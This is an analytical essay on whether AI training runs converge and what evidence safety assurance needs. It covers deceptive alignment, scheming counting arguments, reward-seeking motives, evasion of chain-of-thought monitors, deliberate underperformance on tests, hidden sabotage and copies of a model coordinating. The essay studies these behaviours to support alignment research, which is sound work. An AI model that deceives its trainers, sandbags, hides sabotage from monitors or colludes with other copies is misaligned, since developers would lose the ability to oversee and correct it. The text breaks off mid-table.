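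If these motives earn about the same reward, something other than reward has to determine which one a model acquires. Redwood Research suggests that a single aim may have an advantage over a kludge because training can reinforce it in more situations. Scheming also requires extra reasoning about when to stop pursuing reward, and that reasoning might weaken if training never uses it. Both arguments about what is easy for networks to learn are plausible, but neither comes with measurements, and Redwood Research expects real models to have blurred mixtures of these types.

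Changing the apparent reason for an action might also influence the outcome. In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable, so that doing so counts as following instructions. They hope training then strengthens obedience rather than a desire to cheat. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, warns that it might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and tie it to other features of the environments where developers use the prompt. Nobody can yet predict which will happen. The honest test has a similar weakness, because a model that doubts the offer may behave well regardless of its goals.

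## Arguments that take evidence from one level and conclude at another

Researchers rarely measure a model's goals directly, so arguments about goals usually start from something easier to observe, such as test scores or the outputs of small networks. Such an argument needs a bridging assumption, which is that convergence at one level implies convergence at another. For example, if someone concludes that Alder and Birch have the same goal because their test scores are equal, they are assuming that only one goal could produce those scores. That assumption is false, because Birch can earn the same scores by trying to satisfy the grader.

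### Deceptive alignment

The best-known argument that crosses levels is in Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training in order to look aligned, so that it can get through training and pursue another goal later. Hubinger distinguishes this from ordinary dishonesty. A language model that copies a common human bug into a function it could write correctly is dishonest in the ordinary sense, but it has no ulterior motive.

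Hubinger borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a business and must choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some want only to keep the child happy, and some are schemers who want the business for their own ends. A schemer who understands the hiring process acts just like a candidate who wants to help. Likewise, a deceptively aligned model and an aligned one behave identically throughout training, so a developer can't tell them apart by observing that behavior.

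Which one training produces therefore depends on its inductive biases. Hubinger says researchers understand these biases poorly, and so considers high and low path dependence separately. Under low path dependence, similar training processes all reach essentially the same simple solution. In both cases, Hubinger assumes that the runs behave alike in training, and asks whether they also learn the same algorithm and generalize in the same way. Only evidence about mechanism or off-distribution behavior would therefore be relevant to this question.

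### The evidence for low path dependence

Hubinger's first piece of evidence is grokking on an arithmetic task. Hubinger infers that whatever happened during the long overtraining made no difference, because the network always ends with the same algorithm.

These experiments measure accuracy on more problems of the same kind. This is unusually informative for a task like modular addition, because there are finitely many sums and any two networks that get them all right compute the same function. But each sum has just one right answer, so the task can't show what happens when several rules fit the training data. Networks can also compute the same function using different algorithms. Clock and pizza networks both add correctly, but researchers still disagree about whether they work in the same way.

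A member of Hubinger's audience also reported that grokking doesn't happen without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Hubinger suggested that weight decay might bring out a preference for simple solutions built into the architecture, or that without it the training signal might be too weak to change the network. Under either explanation, the outcome depends on a training setting.

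The other piece of evidence comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They compared two ways of getting a network that classifies every training example correctly. One is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method of adjusting the weights in small steps. The other is to keep drawing random weights and discard every network that doesn't fit. If S is the training set and f is a function that fits it, random sampling produces f with probability

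P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(f) is the chance that a network with random weights computes f, and P(S) is the chance that it fits the training set. Random sampling would take far too long in practice, so Mingard and colleagues estimated these probabilities with Gaussian processes, statistical models that match random networks exactly as the networks become infinitely wide.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. It trained on 10,000 images, and the researchers then recorded how it labeled 100 others from the same collection. They treated each possible set of 100 labels as a different function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible functions. They trained the network a million times and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process.

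The two methods agreed closely. Under both, the same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability, and the two estimates for each function usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for film reviews, ionosphere measurements and pictures of clothing, though they used only 50 test items for the first two. They also found smaller differences that depended on the training method and settings such as batch size.

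Hubinger describes this as a comparison of the final weights, but the researchers compared only labels on 50 or 100 familiar items. Their result also doesn't show that different runs agree, because SGD could match random sampling perfectly even if every seed gave a different model. For example, a function with a probability of 5% under both methods would turn up in 5% of training runs, and the other 95% would produce something else.

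The result is better evidence on another of Hebbar and Hubinger's questions, whether the inductive bias has a closed form. If SGD behaves like random sampling, a researcher could in principle calculate how likely each outcome is without following training. But a factor of ten is a wide margin for a rare outcome. If random sampling produced a dangerous model 1% of the time, SGD might produce one 0.1% of the time or 10% of the time. Mingard and colleagues could not measure SGD's probabilities for functions with many errors, because training never produced any.

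### From low path dependence to goals

Hubinger then asks which goal a low-path-dependence process would produce. The argument assumes that developers train on such varied and difficult examples that a model must fully understand what they want in order to succeed. Three kinds of model could do this:

| Kind of model | Why it behaves well | What its objective must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the intended goal | The whole intended goal |
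| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to find out what the developers want and do it | Where to look for what they want |
| Deceptively aligned | It has another long-term goal, and behaving well gets it through training | Any simple long-term goal |

Hubinger pictures each model as a world model, a procedure for finding good plans, and an objective. All three kinds of model need a good world model and a good planner, so their differences in complexity come mainly from their objectives. The intended goal is probably complicated, and a reliable pointer to it is complicated too, but a deceptive model's objective could be as simple as getting gold coins. If training favors the simplest model that fits, it favors deceptive models, and their advantage grows as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

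Suppose each extra bit in a model's shortest description halves its probability. A deceptive model whose description is 10 bits shorter than an aligned one's is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. Hubinger doesn't know how large the aligned model's disadvantage is, but he thinks developers might be able to overcome 10 bits with a fairly modest intervention, while 10,000 bits might require them to rethink training altogether.

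A preference for fast models, however, would count against deception, because a deceptive model has to work out that it should behave well for now, while an internally aligned model can act on its goal directly. Hubinger doubts that this will help much, because a strong preference for models that need little computation would hurt performance. In one experiment with translation models, the smallest models that fit the training data did worst on new text.

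The evidence here is on-distribution behavior in small networks, and the conclusion is about the goals of very capable models. Connecting them requires assuming that the bias behind the labels on 100 images also selects among goals that produce identical behavior in training. The experiment can't test this assumption because Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels to the test items. By that standard, an aligned model and a deceptive one that agree on every familiar input are the same function, so the experiment would estimate their combined probability but not the probability of each.

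The argument also changes what "simple" means. Mingard and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the share of inputs that lie close to another input with a different label, whereas Hubinger's argument is about the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith finds that discussions of this topic are often vague about which kind of simplicity is meant and how SGD is supposed to select for it. A network could be biased toward smooth functions without being biased toward goals with short descriptions.

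Hubinger defends one part of the link between levels, the claim that all three kinds of model need roughly the same world model, because hard enough training would require one. Hubinger gives less support for dividing models into three parts, offering the division as a convenient picture that models won't necessarily match.

In the talk, Hubinger acknowledges most of these limits, leaning only "a little bit" toward low path dependence, treating the two cases as ends of a continuum, and saying that simplicity and speed are only part of the inductive bias. Hubinger doesn't intend the three kinds of model as a complete list, and expects real models to be a messy mix of them.

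### The case for high path dependence

Hubinger also expects deception under high path dependence, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on grokking or on Mingard's experiments. In this version, a model first learns rough proxies for what the developers want. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. The model then contains information about the training objective that its proxies don't reflect, and SGD can improve its performance by making it use that information.

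SGD could give the model a pointer to what the developers want, but getting the pointer exactly right may take many steps. Hubinger compares this to a duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother. The rule usually works, but it fails if a person raised the duckling, and learning more about ducks later won't correct it. SGD could instead turn the model's existing proxies into long-term goals, which Hubinger thinks is a much smaller change. The model would then work out that it should behave well until training is over. From then on, every long-term goal would earn the same reward, so training would put almost no pressure on the goal to change. Runs would therefore converge on deception but could produce models with different long-term goals.

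Hubinger draws a conclusion about goals from a story about how mechanisms develop. He supports parts of the story with indirect evidence. For example, developers use far more computation for pretraining than for fine-tuning, which suggests that most performance comes from knowledge of the world. In the talk, he cites no experiment in which training turned a proxy into a long-term goal.

Hubinger cites three findings as evidence of high path dependence, but only the first is at the right level. In the BERT experiment, runs that matched on familiar sentences differed widely on unfamiliar ones, which is the kind of difference Hubinger's definition covers. The second is that reinforcement learning sometimes works and sometimes fails under the same setup. But a run that fails hasn't converged with the others even in training, so it is weak evidence about models that all perform well there. The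 third is that researchers can get a statistically significant result by repeating a run and reporting the best one. This involves differences in test scores, which Jordan showed can be mostly luck with a particular set of test items.

Even the BERT result doesn't show that the path mattered. Suppose that among all the networks that fit the training data, weighted by how often random sampling would find them, 60% take the shortcut and 40% follow the correct rule. If SGD matched random sampling exactly, it would produce both kinds of model in those proportions. The BERT result and Mingard's could therefore both hold for the same training process, although Hubinger presents them as evidence for opposite cases. Better evidence that the path matters comes from changing the path while keeping the data the same. Lu and colleagues did this by training on the same two bodies of text in opposite orders,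 and found that refusal fell by different amounts. They ran each order only once, however, so chance may explain some of the difference.

### The claim that a model is its dataset

Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, argues for an extreme form of convergence. After about a year of training generative models at OpenAI, Betker was struck by how similar the runs were. With enough weights and enough training on the same data, different image-generation architectures produced the same images. Betker concludes that a model's behavior is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that a name like "ChatGPT" or "Claude" refers to a dataset, not to a set of weights.

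The post gives no measurements, and its evidence is an experienced engineer's impression of on-distribution outputs. The claim is reasonable for those outputs, since two models that both match the same training data very closely must also be close to each other. The engineer observed that both models had picked up fine details, such as which photographs people tend to take, which suggests that they did match the data closely.

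But the conclusion covers all behavior, so it also needs the assumption that closely matching the training data determines a model's behavior on other inputs. Betker doesn't defend this assumption, and experiments contradict it. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (2024) trained networks on data that fit both a counting rule and a hierarchical rule. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers, the type behind current language models, learned different rules depending on the seed and hyperparameters. With the same data, whether the runs converged on one rule depended on the architecture.

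One could rescue the claim by defining "dataset" more broadly. It would have to include the order of the examples, given the results of Lu and colleagues. For an assistant trained with reinforcement learning, it would also have to include every response the model wrote during training and the reward for each. But the model helps to produce those responses, so two runs of the same recipe would have different datasets, and the claim would no longer imply that the runs converge.

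### From shared representations to shared values

Another argument of this kind starts from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that larger networks come to represent the world in similar ways. If capable models share concepts, including those of honesty and harm, perhaps they will also share values.

Hubinger's three kinds of model show why this doesn't follow. All three understand equally well what the developers want, but they use that understanding differently. Birch also needs a good representation of what the user wants, since most tests check for it. If anything, a deceptive model needs a more accurate picture of its developers' wishes than an honest but clumsy one.

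Someone defending the inference would have to show that training tends to connect a model's choices to its concept of what people want, rather than to some other concept it also has. A shared, accurate concept could make that connection easier to learn, because SGD would not also have to build the concept. Hubinger describes this path to corrigible alignment and considers it more likely than internal alignment but less likely than deception. We can't tell from measurements of representations alone which concept training will connect to the model's choices.

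### Counting functions and counting settings

Carlsmith's report also contains a counting argument for scheming. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to perform well in training. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers the looser claim that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that the possibility deserves serious weight.

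Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. By the same reasoning, they argue, training should produce networks that only memorize their training examples, because such networks can do anything on new data and so outnumber those that generalize, which must behave in a specific way. For example, a network trained on 992 addition problems could in principle give any of 19,999 answers to each of the roughly 100 million other problems with numbers of up to four digits. Almost none of the functions that fit the training problems get even half of the others right, but trained networks do generalize.

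Belrose and Pope add that ordinary training avoids networks that do well on the training set and badly on new data, even though such networks exist. Other researchers deliberately trained networks to behave this way, and got nearly perfect scores on the training set and chance scores on new data. Belrose and Pope blame the argument's failure on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to prefer any of them.

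In the comments, Hubinger answered that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or weight settings that produce them, and that a simple function has far more of these than a complex one. Suppose a tiny network has 100 bits of weights, and training leaves 20 yes-or-no inputs unseen. About a million functions (2²⁰) fit the training data, and only one gets every unseen input right. Counting functions therefore puts the chance of learning the correct function at about one in a million.

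If we now count settings of the weights, the rule takes 30 bits to write and the other 70 can have any value, which gives 2⁷⁰ settings. A lookup table might take 60 bits, 20 of which hold its answers to the unseen inputs. Those 20 bits and the 40 unused ones can have any value, so all the lookup tables together have 2⁶⁰ settings. The correct rule now has 1,024 times as many settings as the tables, so a setting picked at random from all of these has a 99.9% chance of implementing the rule.

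Counting parameter settings explains why networks generalize, but it doesn't settle whether they scheme. Suppose the 20 bits that specify a model's goal must have exact values in a helpful model but can have any values in a schemer. There are then about a million schemers for every helpful model. But if scheming also requires 25 bits of machinery that a helpful model doesn't need, helpful models outnumber schemers by 32 to 1. A later commenter argued that this machinery takes few extra bits, because anyone worried about powerful AI is already assuming a model that can plan and deceive. Nobody has measured either bit count in a real network.

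Hubinger accepted that researchers don't understand the space of weights well enough to count this way. The original talk was also less clear about what was being counted. Its claim that there is essentially one internally aligned model can't be a count of weight settings, because reordering the neurons alone would produce many. Belrose and Pope reject indifference in general, not just over functions. One of them said in the comments that a calculation based on the real distribution of initial weights would be sound but wouldn't be a counting argument.

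Belrose and Pope themselves argue from behavior to goals. They conclude that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less because networks do well on new examples much like their training examples. But a schemer would do well on those examples too, so this evidence doesn't show that training avoids schemers, though it does show that counting functions is a bad method.

Belrose and Pope's bridging assumption is that a goal is just a summary of patterns in behavior, so questions about goals reduce to questions about behavior seen in the training data. They defend this at some length, arguing, for instance, that a network with a separate slot for its goal would be inefficient because it would have to keep information useful only for goals it doesn't have. But even if goals are patterns in behavior, they include behavior in situations that training never covered, and Belrose and Pope say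 that which patterns will hold in such situations is an open question. Their estimate of 0.1% therefore has much less support than their criticism of the counting argument.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the dispute with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord joins two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if its distance from the center along a radius is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is a random point inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

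One commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The reply was that a selection process can make a rare outcome normal. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, yet evolution reliably produces legs. The post's author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train models.

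Mingard's experiments are evidence about how to count possible training outcomes. If SGD behaves like drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the training data, the count should be over settings of the weights, in proportion to how often initialization produces them. This would have to hold for large models and for behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and the experiments cover neither.

### Whether the levels go together

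All these arguments would be stronger if convergence at one level usually came with convergence at the others. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger conjecture something close to this. They suggest that the answers to their eight questions might be correlated across tasks and architectures because of a "general factor of path dependence", much as people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. They also allow that the properties could vary independently.

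If they are right, evidence from an easy level is useful even without a strict proof. A developer whose runs agree closely on ordinary requests could reasonably expect them to agree more than most on unfamiliar ones. Some findings fit this. In the image experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, runs of BiT disagreed less than runs of ResNet-50 on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, but the BiT runs shared a pretrained base, which could explain both results. Larger Pythia models became more alike in their next-token predictions, and their previous-token heads developed along more similar curves, so both behavior and one aspect of mechanism became more similar.

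Other findings count against using the conjecture in this way. In the question-formation experiments, runs that agreed completely on familiar sentences could follow opposite rules on others. When runs already agree completely on familiar data, developers can't use that agreement to predict which recipes will give consistent results elsewhere, however strong the general correlation is. Runs of modern models often agree completely on the ordinary requests that developers test most.

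In the BERT experiment, the runs all failed on passives but varied widely on swapped subjects and objects, so agreement didn't carry over even from one kind of unfamiliar sentence to another. The branches that Lu and colleagues trained had nearly equal refusal rates before preference training and very different ones after it. These results suggest that convergence at one level is weakly correlated with convergence at the next, and that the correlation depends on the task. Convergence at one level is therefore a reason to test for it at the next, but weak evidence that it exists there.

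A proper test of the conjecture would take many recipes, run each with many seeds, and measure agreement at several levels. If the conjecture is right, ranking the recipes by agreement would give roughly the same order at every level. Studies so far mostly examine one or two levels for a handful of recipes, and they measure agreement in different ways, so combining their results can't replace such a test.

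### Why independence is harder to prove

Kirk points out in the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's post that low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence, which affects how to read all of this evidence. One pair of divergent runs shows that a recipe's outcome can vary, but showing that it doesn't vary requires near-equivalence on almost all inputs and across almost all runs.

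If two models agree on all of n randomly chosen inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of inputs of that kind. Agreement on 10,000 requests therefore still allows a disagreement rate of up to about 0.03%, or 300 cases a day for an assistant that handles a million requests a day. This limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test set, not to kinds of input that the test left out.

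Testing existing models on more inputs doesn't show what further training runs would produce. If 5% of a recipe's runs turn out like Birch and the rest like Alder, a company needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of getting at least one Birch. If only 1% do, it needs 299. The company must also be able to recognize a Birch, which it can't do with ordinary requests. These figures cover a single recipe, and each small change to it would need its own tests.

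A pair of divergent training runs shows that runs can differ at the level where the difference was found, but not how often they do. The cause may also be a random draw from many solutions rather than the order in which the network learned things. Researchers are more likely to publish a difference, because finding one is a definite result, while finding none shows only that their own tests didn't detect one. We should therefore expect a growing list of recipes whose runs diverge, even if most recipes give consistent results.

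## Which level safety assurance needs

Safety assurance is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Whether the argument requires training runs to converge depends on where its evidence comes from.

If the company wants to release Alder, it can test Alder. The results hold for those weights even if every other run of the recipe would have produced a model like Birch. Convergence between runs doesn't matter here, though the tests still have to cover the ways customers will use the assistant.

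The company might instead retrain from the same recipe and rely on Alder's tests to release the new model, or test a small model before training a large one in the same way. In both cases it uses evidence from one run to support a claim about another, so the runs must converge at the level the claim is about. If the company claims that the new model refuses harmful requests as often as Alder does, the runs must agree in refusal rate, but they can differ in loss and circuits. A claim that the new model shares Alder's motive requires the runs to agree in motive, which equal refusal rates don't establish.

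A developer can also check a model partway through training and rely on the result for the finished model. This requires the property to persist through the rest of training. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm that a model answers questions honestly, but only while the model is below a certain level of intelligence. A developer could use the method early but would then have to assume that the model stays honest as it becomes more capable. Correcting the model midway carries the same risk, because later training could erase a "shallow patch" that isn't well connected to the rest of the model.

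*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a mid-training check that would go out of date. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of attempts and in a random place in the rest. A typical mouse first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. It spent a long time in each stage and switched between them quickly. Anyone who examined it in the middle stage would have concluded that it was seeking the corner, and its steady performance would not have shown that a change was coming. This change improved the policy, but a similar one could replace a good policy with a bad one.

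Checks on a finished model come too late for some decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for focusing on justifying a system after development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage risks throughout a system's life. A developer who follows that practice must decide whether to start a training run, whether to continue it, and whether an updated model is still safe. Some of these decisions will depend on evidence from other runs or earlier snapshots.

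### When average behavior is enough

On-distribution behavior can be enough for safety assurance if no single error matters much and training continues while the model is in use. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. If customers start sending an AI assistant a new kind of request, it may handle those requests badly for a while, but the developer adds them to the training data and the assistant adapts before its mistakes add up to much harm.

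Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions the model makes before it has learned from a given one, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's target is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most about

ρ × k × √T.

The average loss per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Ignoring constant factors, this bound improves on the worst case, ρ, only once T exceeds k². If the assistant makes 1,000 decisions before it learns from any one of them, the bound is uninformative for the first million decisions. After 100 million, the average loss is at most a tenth of the worst case.

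The proof requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, which neural networks don't have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway, because the experiments he knows of fit the theory. The argument also assumes that the developer can reward the right behavior. If faulty tests reward rigged functions, further training on those tests will make Birch rig more functions. Christiano warns that even in a low-stakes world, things could get worse in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand.

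Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to supply a trustworthy reward. Their system is an AI research agent that works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, after which the company resets the data center. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The safety case makes four claims:

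- Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
- Any system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, while the system is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

If the second claim holds, every run that learns to play well has a low error rate. This safety case requires the runs to converge only in having a low error rate, so their circuits and goals can differ. Part of the evidence for that low rate would be a mathematical proof, so the company wouldn't have to train many models to estimate it.

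The last claim depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose that sabotaging a research project takes 100 bad actions, and that the agent takes 10,000 actions per session with an error rate of 0.1%. It then averages 10 errors per session. If the errors were independent, 100 in one session would practically never happen. But an agent that wanted to sabotage research could make 100 in one session and none in the next nine, so the same average is consistent with sabotage in 10% of sessions. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each error and rely on frequent retraining and resets to stop errors from accumulating. They acknowledge that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating.

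The approach fails if a single action can do great damage, because retraining would come too late. A model could also behave well until it had such an opportunity. Buhl and colleagues reply that some of the most valuable early uses, such as alignment research in a closed environment, may be low-stakes. They add that developers might extend the method by checking several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. They consider the whole argument "not strong with current techniques". One major gap is that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward.

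Average behavior is therefore a reasonable standard for an assistant whose patches a programmer reviews and can undo, provided the review is reliable, but a poor one for an assistant that can delete a company's only copy of its data.

### Bounding unfamiliar behavior

Models cause harm through what they do, and much of the worst harm is likely to occur in unfamiliar situations. If a company could show that Alder almost never acts harmfully on any kind of input it will receive, including rare ones, the company wouldn't need to know Alder's circuits or goals.

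Testing can't easily show that a model is safe. Even three million tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the model gives no more than about one harmful response per million requests of the kinds tested. They would set no limit on its behavior for other kinds of input.

One reply is that the company can watch for harmful behavior as it happens instead of predicting which inputs will cause it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system for use during training and evaluation. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which also examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if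 they can't rule out a violation within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

Monitoring makes unfamiliar inputs less dangerous, but harm can still occur before anyone responds, and a monitor may miss it altogether. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, a company can't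 assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work on the next.

### The case for understanding mechanisms

A test covers one input at a time, but a fact about a model's mechanism could cover a whole class of inputs. If the company could prove that no information about the grader reaches the part of Alder that chooses between patches, it would know that Alder can't choose a patch to please the grader, even on untested inputs.

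In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that safe alignment requires knowing how training data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behavior outside training. Networks that do equally well in training can differ in mechanism and therefore generalize differently. Developers mostly align models by choosing the data the models learn from, such as sample responses or human preferences, and this shapes the internal computation only indirectly.

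They also explain why even training data that single out the right behavior may not be enough. The explanation comes from singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian learning works in models such as neural networks. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has a loss that is Δℓ higher than that of a complex, aligned one, while the aligned solution has a complexity that is Δλ higher. After n training examples, the log-odds in favor of the misaligned solution are roughly

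Δλ × log n − n × Δℓ.

The learner therefore favors the misaligned solution as long as n / log n is less than Δλ/Δℓ. If Δℓ is 0.001 nats and Δλ is 100, the switch to the aligned solution comes at about 1.4 million examples. Nobody knows Δλ or Δℓ for a real model, however, and a developer might stop training too early.

The complexity in this formula is the local learning coefficient, which is lower when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well. Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on the mouse experiment. Across 25 runs, the average estimate rose from about 28 in the first stage to 126 in the corner-seeking stage and 329 in the cheese-seeking stage, as the theory predicts. It drifted down during the final stage, although the agents' behavior hardly changed. The measurement apparently detected an internal change that a behavioral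 test would miss. But the researchers chose the experiment's settings because those settings produced all three stages most often, and the exact relationship between Bayesian learning and ordinary training is still unknown.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer a possible objection, that machine learning has advanced this far with very little theory. Engineers first improved steam engines by trial and error. As pressures and temperatures rose, accidents killed people, governments investigated, and safe design came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison makes it plausible that developers will need theory as AI systems enter more extreme conditions. It doesn't show that a theory of neural networks will be as manageable as thermodynamics, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

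Some researchers cite sparse autoencoders as a sign of progress, but these tools can give different features for the same model, and several circuits can pass the same tests. To be useful for safety, an explanation has to hold on untested inputs. Researchers usually check explanations on a sample of inputs, which has the same limitation as testing behavior, since neither establishes what happens on other inputs. Only an argument from the weights would avoid this problem, and nobody can yet make one for a large model's motives.

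### Why goals might matter

A capable model might recognize when someone is testing it and behave well only then. Passing more tests of the same kind would give no assurance about real use. The company would need to know whether the model has any reason to act differently when it isn't being tested, which is a question about its goals.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that motives matter even for models that never plot against anyone. A fitness-seeking model, which wants reward or something close to it, tries to do well only where someone might check. If developers ask it for safety research, which is hard to judge, it may produce "Potemkin" work that looks convincing but isn't sound. Redwood Research accepts that a well-meaning model could also do poor work in such areas, because training gave it little useful feedback.

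The right precautions also depend on the motive. Suppose the company uses one copy of Birch to monitor another. If each copy cares only about its own reward, the monitor has no obvious reason to protect the other copy, and would report it if reporting earned a reward. Two schemers with the same long-term goal would have a reason to cooperate. Developers might also be able to satisfy a fitness-seeker without using many resources, by giving it most of the reward it wants in return for good behavior. That offer wouldn't satisfy a model that wanted control of the world's resources.

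A model's motives may also change after release, even if its weights stay the same. Redwood Research worries that one copy of a model could adopt an ambitious goal during a long task and spread it to other copies through shared notes or memory. It cites a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. Redwood Research calls the whole analysis speculative, but the possibility is a good reason to keep checking a model in use, especially if its copies can influence one another.

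Goals are hard to measure, as the reward-seeking experiments on o3 showed. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this problem by showing only that a model isn't passing up large rewards during training, which doesn't require a definition of scheming. But showing this would help only if the reward reliably tracks what the developer wants.

If we had a complete table of what Alder would do on every input, a claim about its goal would add no information about its behavior while its weights stayed fixed. The table would cover long conversations and inputs containing clues about whether a test is under way, so another assistant with the same table would act identically in every situation and cause the same harm. However, models with matching behavior can still respond differently to further training.

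Nobody could fill in such a table, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible requests of just 100 tokens. A goal is a useful description because it is short and predicts much of the table. "Birch wants a high score" predicts what Birch will do when tests are faulty, when it can edit the tests, and in many other situations the company hasn't tried.

Such a description can be wrong, so the company should judge it by its predictions. For example, the rankings predicted most of the maze agents' choices, but they would be poor assurance if the choices they missed included the dangerous ones. Evidence about goals is probably most useful for deciding where to look for harmful behavior. With Birch, the company should look at cases where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. The company still ultimately has to limit the harm that the model does in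 use.

### The limits of repeated runs

Suppose the company trains ten models independently from one recipe, and all ten turn out well. If a share p of the recipe's runs go wrong, the chance of ten good outcomes is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

The company can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of runs go wrong. The table gives the corresponding limit for other numbers of runs when all of them are good.

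| Runs, all good | Highest failure rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

These are upper limits, not best guesses. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees ten good runs, they would estimate a 1 in 12 chance (about 8%) that the next run goes wrong. A developer with other reasons to trust the recipe might estimate a lower chance.

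The limit also holds only if the company recognizes every bad model. If its tests detect only half of them, the limit after ten apparently good runs rises from 26% to 52%. The runs must be independent too. Ten assistants fine-tuned from one base model count as ten runs for problems that start in fine-tuning, but as only one for problems inherited from pretraining.

Companies train very few frontier models, so they can't reach the lower rows of this table with full-size runs. They can repeat smaller runs more cheaply, but must then assume that the larger model will behave the same way. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment consistently only in their largest models, so a hundred small-model runs that showed no misalignment could have given a precise but misleading answer about a large model.

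Repeated runs are also less useful than they seem for a model that already exists, because a company with a test that separates good runs from bad ones can apply it to the model it plans to release. Other runs help mainly when the test is too expensive to repeat on every model, or when the company is deciding whether to train a model.

### What OpenAI carries between models

OpenAI faced a decision of that kind in August 2026, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and early signs that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI was using evidence from smaller runs to judge a larger one, but it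 gave no criterion for how similar the runs must be. It also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. With repeated checks, assurance depends less on behavior persisting, because each result has to hold only until the next check.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, most of the alignment evidence it reported came from testing that model. The OpenAI system card and the safety overview describe several kinds of evidence:

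| Evidence | Used for | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An alignment evaluation that can block internal use | The model tested | The tests cover the important risks |
| A simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | The model tested | The tasks resemble later use |
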